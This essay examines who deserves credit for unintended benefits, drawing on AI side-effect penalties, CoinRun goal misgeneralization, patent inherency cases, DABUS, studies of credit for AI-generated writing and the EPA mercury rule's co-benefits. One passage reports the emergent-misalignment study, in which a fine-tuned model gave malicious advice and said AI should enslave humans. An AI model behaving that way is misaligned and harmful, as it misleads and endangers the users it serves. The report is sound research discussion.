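Lindner and colleagues conclude that a penalty must take into account which changes are good, and that specifying this is still an open problem. A designer who assigns a value to clear drains also changes what the robot intends. If the robot loses 2 points for taking route A and gains 3 for a cleared drain, route A scores 11. Route B matches that score only if we guarantee both the cleared drain and the 1-point saving, so the robot now intends both. A list of good side effects cannot include the ones its author never thought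 of, so rewarding unanticipated benefits would require a more general account of what people value.

### When the machine and its maker have different aims

Whether a machine intended a benefit and whether its owner did are separate questions. If route B really takes only 1 point off the first robot's score, but its owner deducts another 2 because she wants the drain cleared, the robot still scores 8 on route A and 7 on route B. It passes the drain to gain one point. The robot does not intend to clear the drain, but its owner does. She is in the same position as a running-app designer who wants people to be healthier.

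CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Researchers rewarded an artificial player for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin directly in front of the player, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. By Ward and colleagues' test, the player had not been running in order to get the coin, because guaranteeing the coin made no difference to its behaviour. Another player, trained with coins in many different places, passed the test because it stopped running to the end once it had the coin.

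Every coin the first player collected in training was a side effect of running to the right, although collecting coins was the researchers' aim. On Larry Wright's account of function, getting coins was the function of the player's habit of running right, because training kept the habit for leading to coins, even though the player did not intend that result. People who want to predict what a trained machine will do in a new place need to know its aim, because the function of its habits shows only what those habits achieved in training.

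Courts have had to decide whose state of mind counts when a program makes a trade. Ashton describes *Quoine v B2C2*, an automated trading case that the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. A fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange left the market without its usual data. B2C2's program then sold at about 250 times the going rate, using a fallback price its programmer had set nine months earlier. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that the contracts rested on a mistake that B2C2 knew about.

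The court reasoned that a program which always gives the same output for the same input has no knowledge of its own, so it examined what the programmer had known when he wrote it. It did not find that he knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, so it rejected Quoine's argument. B2C2 was therefore legally entitled to a windfall it had not planned. The court's approach is harder to apply to a machine that learns, because its programmer may not have written the rule that produced the windfall.

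### Abilities that nobody trained for

Large language models often acquire habits and skills that their developers did not specifically teach. The best-known recent example is harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and did not tell them. The trained model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. About a fifth of its answers to a set of selected questions were of this kind. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

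Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training such a model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour in general. They were testing for this effect, so they were aiming at the improvement, even though each example covered only a narrow task. If the same improvement had appeared before anyone had tried to produce it, it would have been an unintended benefit.

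In its 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training one version of the model by rewarding correct final answers in the right format. The model began to write out longer reasoning and to check and revise its steps, though nobody had shown it how. But the researchers were trying to produce better reasoning by rewarding results, so this case resembles the legislator who expects a law of contract to make traders richer. DeepSeek has a good claim to design credit for the better reasoning, and a weaker one for the particular methods the model found.

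Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. In April 2026, Anthropic similarly said that it had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

This is the company's own description, and Anthropic has an interest in not appearing to have built a hacking tool. Even if the description is accurate, Anthropic may have expected the ability without making it a training target. Finding mistakes is part of writing good code, which Anthropic was certainly trying to improve, and the company had tested earlier models for dangerous computer security skills.

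### What would earn the developer design credit

A prediction helps to show intent only if it influenced what the developer did. The test for robots works here too. If Anthropic would have made every training decision the same way even if another company had already offered a free tool that found the same flaws, it did not intend the ability, however confidently its engineers predicted it. Plans and budgets from before the training run would be the best evidence, particularly if they show that somebody chose data or tasks to produce the ability.

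The prediction need not be confident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner remark that when success is unlikely, as with a lottery ticket, we tend to say that a person "hopes" for an outcome rather than intends it. Ashton points out that the law treats a killing as intended even if the murderer's attempt was unlikely to succeed. The law's approach is better for design credit, because a developer who adds security exercises to the training data, thinking they have a one in ten chance of producing a useful skill, is still aiming at that skill. But the prediction does have to be specific. A company that expects its model to become "more capable" can claim credit for general improvement, but not for each ability that appears.

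Testing a finished model can show that it has an ability, but doesn't by itself make that ability part of what the model is for. It can do so if the company uses the result to choose which model to release. Suppose a company trains four versions of a model for general coding, finds that one is much better at detecting security flaws, and releases it for that reason. The company has then selected the ability, as breeders select a trait they did not create. Anyone assessing such a claim should ask when the company gave its reason, because a company that runs a hundred tests can almost always find one afterwards on which its chosen version came first.

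Keeping a model for a side effect can make that effect an intended benefit, as happened when sildenafil was kept for a new use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, instead of releasing it generally, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. From then on, detecting flaws was part of what the company supplied the model to do, and it can claim design credit for that use. That credit does not apply to the earlier training run. The company also remains responsible for the model's ability to attack software, because a developer who has documented that ability foresees that somebody may use it.

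## Accidental inventions and AI-generated work: who gets the credit

Patent courts have decided for well over a century who, if anyone, gets credit for a useful result that nobody was trying to produce. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited period, now usually twenty years. In return, the inventor publishes a description of how to make and use it. The invention must also be new. A patent is invalid if an earlier product, process or publication already contained everything the patent claims, in which case lawyers say the earlier one "anticipated" the invention.

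Accidents matter in patent law when an inventor wants a patent on something she found by luck, or when a rival attacks her patent by showing that someone else had already produced the same thing by luck.

### Candle fat in a steam engine

In 1854 Richard Tilghman patented a way of splitting fat into glycerine and fatty acids by heating it with water under high pressure. Manufacturers made candles from the harder acids and soap from the oily one. Tilghman later sued the soap and candle makers William Procter and James Gamble for using his process.

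Tilghman's process may have happened by accident before he thought of it. A man named Perkins had lubricated a steam engine's piston with tallow, which brought fat, water, heat and pressure together, and the scum on the water that came out may have been fat acid. In *Tilghman v. Proctor* (January 1881), the U.S. Supreme Court said this did not matter, because nobody had understood how the scum formed and no candle maker had learned anything from it. The Court said it would be "absurd" to claim that people had anticipated Tilghman if they had produced the acids "accidentally and unwittingly" while pursuing other results.

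The U.S. Supreme Court's *Eibel Process Co. v. Minnesota & Ontario Paper Co.* (1923) concerned a machine that forms paper from liquid pulp on a moving wire screen. Eibel raised one end of the screen so that gravity would speed up the pulp until it kept pace with the screen at the point where the paper forms. Earlier manufacturers had also sloped the screen, but for another purpose. The court found no evidence that their slope had produced Eibel's result, and added that accidental results that nobody intended or appreciated would not have counted as an earlier invention anyway. It treated the steeper slope as an invention because Eibel had found the cause of an old defect and used the slope to cure it.

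In 1898 a lower court, the Second Circuit, had applied the same principle to coated stencil paper in *Wickelman v. A. B. Dick Co*. It held that earlier accidental production did not defeat a patent when the operator had not recognised how the result came about and nobody had learned from it. Under these rulings, Perkins gets causal credit for whatever acid his engine made, but the person who understood the process is still treated as its inventor.

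### A drug that forms in the body

In *Schering Corporation v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003), the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court that hears patent cases, held that an unrecognised result defeated a later patent. Schering had patented loratadine, the allergy drug sold as Claritin, in 1981. The body converts loratadine into another compound, DCL, which also relieves allergies without causing drowsiness. Schering patented DCL in 1987. When other companies prepared to sell loratadine after the first patent expired, Schering sued them under the second, which had longer to run.

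The 1981 patent did not mention DCL, but it included instructions for giving loratadine to patients, and the evidence showed that patients who took loratadine always formed DCL. In one set of studies, all 864 patients formed measurable amounts. The Federal Circuit therefore held that the 1981 patent had anticipated the compound, even if no expert at the time could have known it was there. If taking loratadine in 2003 would infringe a patent on DCL, the 1981 instructions to take loratadine had already disclosed DCL.

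The judges distinguished Tilghman's and Eibel's cases because nobody had clearly shown in either one that the earlier machines produced the later invention, whereas DCL formed every time under normal conditions. They also distinguished a 1964 case about the element americium, in which an earlier nuclear process would have made at most a billionth of a gram of the element in forty tons of radioactive material. Schering could still have patented DCL in a pure, isolated form, because the 1981 patent did not explain how to isolate it.

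Judge Newman (2003) dissented when the full court declined to rehear *Schering Corp. v. Geneva Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* She objected that DCL was a new compound, and that Schering's inventor had discovered it, isolated it and worked out its structure. This was an achievement, but a patent on the compound in every form would have rewarded it by letting Schering control the use of an older drug, whose effects patients would get whether or not anybody had studied DCL.

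### Does the public already have the benefit?

Judges often say that an unrecognised feature of an earlier product can anticipate an invention only if experts would have recognised it. Burk and Lemley (2005) argue in *Inherency* that the cases do not follow this rule, and that the outcome depends on whether the public was already benefiting from the invention, even without knowing why.

This explains a case from 1909 better than a rule about knowledge does. Some of a manufacturer's defective light bulbs had the wire arrangement that Edison later patented, but the manufacturer noticed the defect and threw the bulbs away. Edison's patent survived because the accident had given the public nothing. In a 2002 case, by contrast, a patent on using broccoli sprouts to prevent cancer failed because people were already eating the sprouts and getting whatever protection they gave.

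The public-benefit theory also explains why somebody can patent a new use of an old drug, as Pfizer did with sildenafil. In a case about buspirone, a drug for anxiety, the court allowed a patent claim on using it to treat sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Treating anxious patients with the drug had not helped people with apnoea.

The theory fits Schering's case less well than Burk and Lemley suggest. Before the date that mattered, Schering had tested loratadine only in secret, so the public had not yet benefited from DCL. The court said this was irrelevant because a published description that enables people to get the result is enough. The theory therefore has to include benefits the public has been taught how to get, as well as those it already has.

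Denying patents on benefits that people get without knowing it also removes one way to pay for the research that reveals them. That research can matter, because people who learn that a food prevents cancer may eat much more of it. Burk and Lemley accept that this knowledge has value, but think it seldom justifies taking away something that the public already uses. Their view is reasonable, since there are other ways to pay for research, but it assumes that somebody else will pay.

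### When recognising a lucky result makes someone an inventor

A person who produces a benefit without recognising it cannot claim it later. American courts require an inventor to "conceive" the invention, which means forming in her mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Burk and Lemley describe a chemist named Chen who made a solution containing two chemicals but misidentified what was in it. By the time he recognised the more valuable one, a rival named Bouchard had already claimed it. At the time, the United States gave priority to whoever invented first, but the court would not count Chen's earlier production of the chemical as his invention.

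Burk and Lemley then suppose that the public had been using Chen's solution and benefiting from the unrecognised chemical. In that case, Bouchard could not have patented the chemical either. An unrecognised benefit can therefore stop someone else from getting a patent even though its producer cannot get one. This is much like the town's fall in burglaries, which the treasurer could count even though the engineer deserved no praise for it.

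An accidental discovery can still meet the requirement of conception. In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, opened a cylinder of gas he needed for research on refrigerants. Nothing came out, though the cylinder weighed as much as before. He and his assistant cut it open and found a waxy white powder, which turned out to resist heat and almost every chemical they tried. Plunkett patented it, and DuPont sold it as Teflon.

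Roy Plunkett did not have Teflon in mind before a gas he had stored turned into it, but by the time he applied for the patent he knew what the powder was, how to make it and what it was good for. Courts accept that in an unpredictable field such as chemistry, an inventor sometimes conceives the invention only when an experiment succeeds. Since 1952, the American patent statute has also prevented the way an invention was made from counting against its patentability.

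Patent law therefore distinguishes intending a result from recognising it. Plunkett made Teflon by accident, but he deliberately investigated what the powder was and whether it was useful. He deserves credit for that work, whereas somebody who had thrown the same cylinder away as faulty would have deserved none.

### DABUS

The question of who recognised an invention took a new form when Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, filed patent applications that named a machine, DABUS, as the inventor. The inventions were a food container with a wall shaped like a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales, and a lamp that flashes to attract attention. Thaler said that DABUS had generated both ideas and had identified their novelty before any person did. He did not claim to be the inventor, but said he was entitled to the patents because he owned the machine.

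In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit rejected the American applications. The patent statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court held to mean a human being. The court expressly left open whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI.

The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in December 2023. It held that an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 must be a natural person, and that owning DABUS did not give Thaler a right to patent what it generated. The court would not extend to ideas the rule for physical property, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. It said the case would have been different if Thaler had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a tool.

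Other countries have mostly agreed that an inventor must be human. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a full bench reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted a patent that named DABUS, though its patent office does not examine whether inventions deserve protection. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor but let Thaler name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

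These courts were interpreting statutes, so they did not decide whether DABUS had produced the ideas or whether anybody deserved credit for them. But the British decision distinguishes owning the source of an idea from having the idea, which supports a similar distinction about credit. Thaler might well deserve credit for building a machine that could design a container. If his account is accurate, though, that is different from credit for designing this container, just as Tilghman's credit for his process did not depend on who owned the boiler.

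### What a human must contribute now

In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told its examiners that each person named as an inventor on an invention made with AI had to have made a significant contribution. The Office borrowed this test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case on joint inventorship. Under the guidance, posing a problem to an AI system would not be enough, but writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution might be. Recognising the value of an AI system's output would not necessarily make someone an inventor, especially if its usefulness would be obvious to others in the field. Someone who carried out a successful experiment with the output might qualify.

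The Office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. Under the replacement, the test for joint inventors applies only between people, so it cannot be used to divide credit for an invention between a person and a machine. The new guidance treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases, even when they generate ideas.

A person who works alone with an AI system must now meet the ordinary test of conception. She needs a specific and settled idea of the whole invention, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research or experimentation. A general goal or a research plan is not enough. If several people worked on the invention, the 1998 test still determines which of them are joint inventors. The guidance applies to examiners but does not bind the courts.

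Suppose a chemist asks a program for molecules that might block an enzyme, receives a thousand structures, and discovers in the laboratory that one works in a way nobody had predicted. She is in much the same position as Plunkett. Calling the system an instrument leaves a difficult case, in which a second chemist asks the same question and the program gives her one molecule, a recipe for making it and a correct account of what it will do. She understands the answer and copies it into a patent application.

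The second chemist could argue that nobody had the idea before she read it. If the program is only an instrument, it cannot have conceived anything, so the definite and complete idea first formed in her mind. But someone who learns of an invention from a colleague's letter also has a complete idea of it, and nobody calls her the inventor. Conception seems to require working out the idea, not just understanding it. On that view the molecule has no inventor, so nobody can patent it under current American law. Neither the guidance nor *Thaler v. Vidal* settles the point.

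### Why using AI may reduce credit but not blame

Outside patent law, people also get credit for writing essays, reports and code. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue that using a large language model makes credit for such work harder to earn but doesn't change the standard for blame.

Their argument starts from a difference between what credit and blame require. A person can be to blame for a bad result she did not intend, if she was reckless or negligent. To deserve credit for a good result, she has to put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice. A language model can remove the need for effort and talent, but not the need for care. A student who hands in a good generated essay therefore deserves little credit for it. If she publishes generated medical advice without checking it and the advice hurts somebody, her lack of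 effort does not excuse her.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues compare the same outcome with and without AI, so the asymmetry they describe differs from the Knobe effect, in which people judge a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one. Their claim could be true even if people were otherwise equally ready to praise and to blame.

This kind of credit is also different from moral praise. Suppose a volunteer uses a language model to write a clear guide for families whose homes have flooded, because she wants to help them. She may show little skill as a writer and so deserve little credit for the prose. But she deserves approval for caring about the families, and it would be odd to withdraw it because the work took ten minutes instead of ten hours. Someone who wrote the same guide by hand to impress an employer would deserve more credit for the writing and less moral praise.

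Porsdam Mann and colleagues draw practical conclusions from the asymmetry. They want researchers to say whether, how and why they used a language model in an article, and to submit the prompts and the generated text as an appendix. They did this themselves after using ChatGPT to produce a brainstorming document. They also think a model should not count as an author of a scientific paper. It can arguably help to analyse data and draft a manuscript, which are two of the four criteria medical editors use, but it cannot be accountable for the result.

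### Achievement gaps

In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm introduced the term "achievement gap" for cases in which automated work produces something good but no worker can claim it as an achievement. This is the reverse of the responsibility gap that writers on AI had long worried about, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. They thought achievement gaps mattered because achieving things is part of what makes work meaningful.

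A translator whose employer now gives her machine translations to check has less chance to earn credit than she used to, though she can still be blamed. She is to blame if she misses a mistake and a customer signs the wrong contract, but if the translation is excellent, people will say that the machine did most of the work.

The translator may still have a chance to achieve something, even if it is a smaller one. Finding one serious error in forty smooth pages can take more skill than translating them, although readers never see the mistakes she removes. Some credit may also belong to other people, such as the engineers who built the system and the translators whose work it learned from. A gap in achievement is not always a reason to reject the technology. A patient who can read her diagnosis in her own language has gained something, even if no translator can take pride in it. But the workers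 lose something, and an employer deciding whether to automate should count that loss against automating.

### Robin's blog post

In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested how the public judges these cases. They recruited about 600 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. After exclusions, 1,802 remained: 463 Americans, 448 Britons, 603 Chinese and 288 Singaporeans.

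Each participant read one of six versions of a story in which Robin publishes a blog post. Robin writes it by hand from information on the internet, generates it with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or generates it with a personalised model further trained on Robin's earlier writing. In every version, Robin only skims the post before publishing it. The post turns out to be full of either useful information that could help many people or disinformation that could harm them. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame Robin deserved for the outcome.

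The table gives the differences in average ratings. The figure in brackets is Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference by the typical spread of people's ratings. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Country | Credit: standard AI compared with no AI | Credit: personalised compared with standard AI | Blame: standard AI compared with no AI | Blame: personalised compared with standard AI |
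|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −24.7 (0.96)* | +17.6 (0.68)* | +5.5 (0.33) | −2.7 (0.16) |
| United Kingdom | −18.5 (0.74)* | +14.3 (0.58)* | +11.4 (0.67)* | +1.8 (0.11) |
| China | −11.8 (0.59)* | +5.1 (0.26) | −3.1 (0.20) | +5.3 (0.34)* |
| Singapore | No usable data | +17.6 (0.68)* | No usable data | +3.7 (0.18) |

Participants in all three countries with usable data gave Robin less credit for using a standard language model than for writing by hand. A programming error spoiled the comparison in Singapore, where participants who should have read nothing about language models were told about them before giving their ratings. Personalising the model restored much of the lost credit, except in China, where the gain was too small to rule out chance. Some participants explained that a personalised model drew on Robin's own earlier work.

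Robin got less credit on average with a personalised model than with no AI in all three countries, by between 4 and 7 points, and the difference in China only just missed significance. Earp and colleagues say that Robin got about as much credit in both cases, which is slightly too strong. The study was not large enough to show that the two ratings were equal.

The results for blame fit the theory less well. In the United States and China, using AI did not significantly change how much blame Robin got. But British participants blamed Robin more for the same careless act when it involved AI, by 11 points for the standard model and 13 for the personalised one, so for them the bar for blame had not stayed the same. Chinese participants blamed Robin more for using the personalised model than the standard one, though this difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for people's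 experience of language models and attitudes to technology.

The researchers did not predict the British result and cannot explain it. They suggest some people may have assumed a personalised model got its errors from Robin's own earlier writing, but that would not explain why the British also blamed Robin for using the standard model. Perhaps they thought anyone who uses a tool known for making things up should check its output more carefully.

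The results also call for caution because the researchers excluded 30% of the British participants, mostly for failing a question about how language models work. The remaining participants may have known more about the technology than the public does, even though the researchers describe the sample as representative in age and gender. Language models have also become much more capable and familiar since 2023, so the size of these differences may have changed.

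If the pattern holds, it makes disclosure harder to enforce. An author who admits to using a standard model can expect less credit for good work and, at least in Britain, more blame for bad work, so she has a reason not to disclose it. Disclosure rules may need checks or penalties.

### Credit for choosing

Robin does almost nothing that could earn credit for judgement, so we can infer little from the experiment about a user who generates fifty drafts, sees what is wrong with forty-nine of them and rewrites the last. Defenders of AI-assisted work often compare such a user to a photographer. In 1884 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, even though a camera made the picture, because the photographer had posed him and chosen the costume, setting and light.

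This comparison partly holds in American copyright law. In September 2022, the US Copyright Office registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose author had made the images with Midjourney, an AI image generator. In February 2023, it cancelled that registration and issued a narrower one, which covered her text and her selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the individual images. In a January 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output, and it was not persuaded that users make an image their own work by picking it. That March, in another case that Thaler had brought, a federal appeals court in Washington held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright.

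Copyright depends on whether someone has expressed something, so this does not settle how much credit good choices deserve. One way to measure the value of a choice is to compare its result with that of a random choice. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 molecules, of which 10 would work. Picking 20 at random would yield 20 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2 working molecules on average. If an expert picks 20 and finds 8 that work, her judgement has increased the yield fortyfold. She did not design any of the eight, but without her choice, or one equally good, the laboratory would probably have found none of them.

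If the program had ranked the molecules and she had taken the top 20, the same eight successes would be no evidence of her judgement. Two users who publish identical results may therefore deserve very different amounts of credit. Records of what each user rejected, and why, would be better evidence of their judgement than the finished work.

How people describe the machine also affects whom they credit. In 2020 Ziv Epstein and three colleagues asked people about a fictional case in which an artist used AI to make a picture. When the researchers called the program an agent that created the picture, participants gave less responsibility to the artist and more to the technology's developer than when the researchers called it the artist's tool, although the human contribution was the same. The Patent Office's decision to call AI an instrument may likewise make users seem more inventive without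 changing anything they did.

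## The mercury rule for power plants: do benefits outside a rule's target count?

When governments decide whether a regulation is worth its cost, they have to decide whether to count benefits outside its target. In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limit the mercury and other toxic pollutants that coal- and oil-burning power plants may release. EPA expected the rule to cost $9.6 billion a year, and it valued the reduction in mercury at only $4–6 million. But the equipment that removes toxic pollutants also reduces fine particles, and EPA valued that reduction at tens of billions of dollars.

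The cleaner air is a co-benefit, or ancillary benefit, meaning a benefit of a regulation other than the one its legal authority is aimed at. Since 2012, EPA has repeatedly changed its position on how much co-benefits matter, usually after a change of president.

### How removing toxic pollutants also removes soot

Burning coal sends mercury, arsenic, acid gases, sulphur dioxide and fine ash up the chimney together, and most control equipment removes more than one of them. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) lists the usual methods:

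- Fabric filters and electrostatic precipitators collect particles, along with the toxic metals in them.
- Scrubbers and injected sorbents remove acid gases such as hydrogen chloride, and also sulphur dioxide.
- Injected activated carbon captures mercury.

Metals such as nickel, lead and arsenic leave the furnace mostly as part of the ash, so a plant cannot filter them out without also capturing the rest of the ash. The rule therefore limits particles as a stand-in for these metals, although EPA's *Compliance Cost, HAP Benefits, and Ancillary Co-Pollutant Benefits* (2020) puts the metals at no more than 0.8% of the particles. (HAP stands for hazardous air pollutant, the legal term for the toxic substances.) Sulphur dioxide matters because it helps form more fine particles after it leaves the chimney.

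EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2011) predicted these emissions from power plants in 2015:

| Pollutant | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 28.7 tons | 8.8 tons |
| Hydrogen chloride | 48,700 tons | 9,000 tons |
| Sulphur dioxide | 3.4 million tons | 2.1 million tons |
| Fine particles released directly | 277,000 tons | 227,000 tons |

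Fine particles account for most of the rule's dollar benefits because EPA could estimate how many people they kill. Earlier studies had measured how death rates rise with particle levels, and EPA used two of them to calculate that the rule would prevent between 4,200 and 11,000 early deaths a year. Preventing these deaths made up more than 90% of the benefits EPA could value in dollars.

EPA put a dollar value on only one effect of mercury, the loss of IQ in children whose mothers eat freshwater fish that someone in the household has caught for recreation. It predicted the rule would save about 511 IQ points a year nationwide and valued them by their effect on lifetime earnings, which comes to roughly $8,000 to $12,000 a point. The calculation left out people who eat fish from shops, any damage to the heart, and every toxic pollutant other than mercury. It also missed an estimated 40 to 45%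 of the people exposed through recreational fishing. The mercury figure is therefore small partly because EPA could measure so little of the harm.

### The balance with and without the particles

EPA's estimates for one year are below, in billions of 2007 dollars. They use a 3% discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit is worth than an immediate one.

| Benefits counted | Benefits | Cost | Benefits minus cost |
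|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury only | 0.004 to 0.006 | 9.6 | about −9.6 |
| All benefits with a dollar value | 37 to 90 | 9.6 | +27 to +80 |

With a discount rate of 7%, the total benefits fall to $33–81 billion and the mercury benefit to at most $1 million, so the choice of rate does not change either answer. The $37–90 billion figure was EPA's total, though people often quote it as the value of the co-benefits alone. It included a few million dollars for mercury, too little to change the rounded figures. It also included about $0.36 billion for reducing carbon dioxide, which is another co-benefit.

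The co-benefits needed to be worth only about 26% of the low estimate ($9.6 billion of $37 billion a year) for the rule to break even. Without any co-benefits, the rule would have broken even only if the unpriced benefits of reducing toxic pollutants were worth almost $9.6 billion a year.

### From *Michigan v. EPA* to the repeal

When Congress created the present programme for toxic air pollutants in 1990, it treated power plants separately from other sources. Other parts of the 1990 law already required the plants to cut pollution. The parties in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court case, agreed that those requirements were expected to have the "collateral effect" of reducing toxic emissions too. Congress therefore told EPA to study the danger that would remain after those reductions, and to regulate only if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". Congress thus wanted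 EPA to count the side effects of one set of rules when deciding whether another was needed.

EPA made that finding in 2000 and confirmed it in 2012. It called regulation appropriate because the emissions endangered people and could be controlled, and necessary because other rules had not removed the danger. It held that cost was irrelevant. The $37–90 billion figure appeared in a separate economic analysis that an executive order required. EPA later told the court that this analysis "played no role" in the finding.

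In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that EPA should have considered cost. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that nobody would call it rational to impose billions of dollars in costs "in return for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits". Supporters of the rule answered that its co-benefits far exceeded its cost, and Justice Kagan's dissent counted as many as 11,000 avoided deaths in its favour. The majority did not decide whether EPA could count co-benefits, because a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and EPA had not relied on them.

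The Environmental Defense Fund's *Final Determination from EPA* explains that the standards stayed in force after the ruling while EPA reconsidered. In April 2016 EPA repeated its finding on two grounds. The first was that the industry could reasonably bear the cost, judged against its revenues and the effect on electricity prices, given the danger from toxic pollutants. Only the second, the 2011 cost-benefit comparison, depended on the co-benefits.

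EPA withdrew the finding in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. It argued that Congress had written this part of the Clean Air Act to control toxic pollutants and had dealt with ordinary particles elsewhere, so only the benefits of reducing toxic pollutants were relevant. EPA still published the $37–90 billion estimate beside its own calculation, because the White House budget office's guidelines, Circular A-4, require agencies to estimate all of a rule's benefits and costs. The standards again stayed in force, because an appeals court had ruled in 2008 that reversing the finding was not enough to take power plants off the list of regulated sources.

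In March 2023, under Joe Biden, EPA restored the finding. It weighed the cost against all the harms from toxic pollutants, including those without a dollar value, and judged that these harms alone justified regulation. It added that co-benefits strengthened the case. The legal basis was the word "appropriate", which the majority in *Michigan* had read as covering all the relevant factors.

EPA tightened the standards in May 2024. It accepted that the 2012 limits already protected the public with an ample margin of safety, but the law also requires it to revise standards "as necessary" when control technology improves. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) explains that EPA based the new limits on what the technology could do and what it cost. In the accompanying economic analysis, EPA estimated that the rule would cost $790 million over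 ten years, with $260 million in health benefits from reducing particles and ozone and $130 million in climate benefits. These benefits totaled $390 million, $400 million less than the cost. EPA put no dollar value on reducing the toxic pollutants, so anyone defending the 2024 rule by its benefits has to argue that these unpriced effects made up the difference.

In February 2026, during Trump's second term, EPA repealed the three main changes made in 2024:

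1. It restored the looser limit on particles, because the cost for each pound removed was higher than it had accepted in similar reviews. It added that costs should weigh more heavily when the remaining cancer risk is low, and put the highest such risk from these metals at a coal plant at 0.3 in a million.
2. It dropped the requirement to monitor particles continuously, which it called an unnecessary expense.
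3. It restored the looser mercury limit for plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, because it doubted that they could all meet the tighter one.

None of these grounds gives weight to the health benefits of fewer particles in the air. EPA did not reopen the 2023 finding, so the 2012 standards still apply.

### Refusing to count a benefit and declining to price it

EPA had already changed its method in January 2026, when it issued a rule on new power-plant turbines without estimating the value of the health benefits from reducing fine particles and ozone. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, reports that the 2024 proposal for the rule had put these benefits at up to $670 million. EPA said its traditional estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision".

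It took the same approach to the mercury repeal. The analysis predicted that power companies would save $670 million between 2028 and 2037, coincidentally the same figure. It acknowledged that fine particles harm health, but Hart-Curran notes that it did not estimate the harm from the additional particles, in dollars or any other unit.

In 2020, by contrast, EPA refused to count the particle benefits in its legal finding but published their estimated value, so anyone who disagreed could add them back. In 2026 a critic has to produce the estimate first. EPA can defend the 2020 exclusion as a reading of the Clean Air Act, whereas the 2026 omission depends on a claim about science.

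An agency can decline to price a benefit and still take it into account. The 2011 analysis marked unpriced benefits with a *B* in its tables, and in 2023 EPA gave great weight to unpriced harms from toxic pollutants. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points out that the 2024 rule also put no dollar value on the pollutants it targeted, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every effect needs a price. But EPA had been estimating deaths from particles for many years, and an official who thinks the dollar values are too precise can still publish a range of deaths. When a table shows $670 million in savings and nothing for health, many readers will treat the blank as an estimate of zero, which is also very precise and almost certainly wrong.

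Environmental and public health groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on 30 March 2026, and a coalition of state attorneys general did so the next day. The court combined the two cases as *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*. By 23 June the parties had filed no significant arguments on the merits, according to the National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026).

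The challengers cannot rely on *Michigan* alone, because it required EPA to consider cost but left open whether co-benefits count. Circular A-4 calls for a complete analysis, but it is a White House instruction to agencies, and outsiders generally cannot enforce it in court. A more promising argument is that an agency acts unlawfully if it entirely ignores an important aspect of a problem. EPA can reply that it discussed the health effects and explained why it did not quantify them. EPA can no longer expect courts to defer to its reading of "necessary" as they deferred to agencies in 2015, because the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024.

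### Indirect harms and indirect benefits

The simplest argument for counting co-benefits is that they are real. A woman who avoids a heart attack because the air is cleaner benefits just as much whether EPA was targeting mercury or soot. Consequentialists will find that sufficient, at least for deciding whether the rule is a good idea, but it does not show that Congress authorized EPA to act on it.

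A second argument starts from the premise, which opponents of the mercury rule usually accept, that indirect harms count. Scalia wrote that "any disadvantage could be termed a cost", including harm that a regulation does to health or the environment. Suppose the scrubbers gave off a gas that killed 5,000 people a year. EPA would have to count those deaths against the rule, though nobody intended them. If the scrubbers instead save 5,000 people whom nobody was trying to save, it is hard to see why EPA should leave them out. The appeals court in Washington accepted in 1999 that indirect harms count, when it told EPA to consider whether reducing ground-level ozone would expose people to more ultraviolet light.

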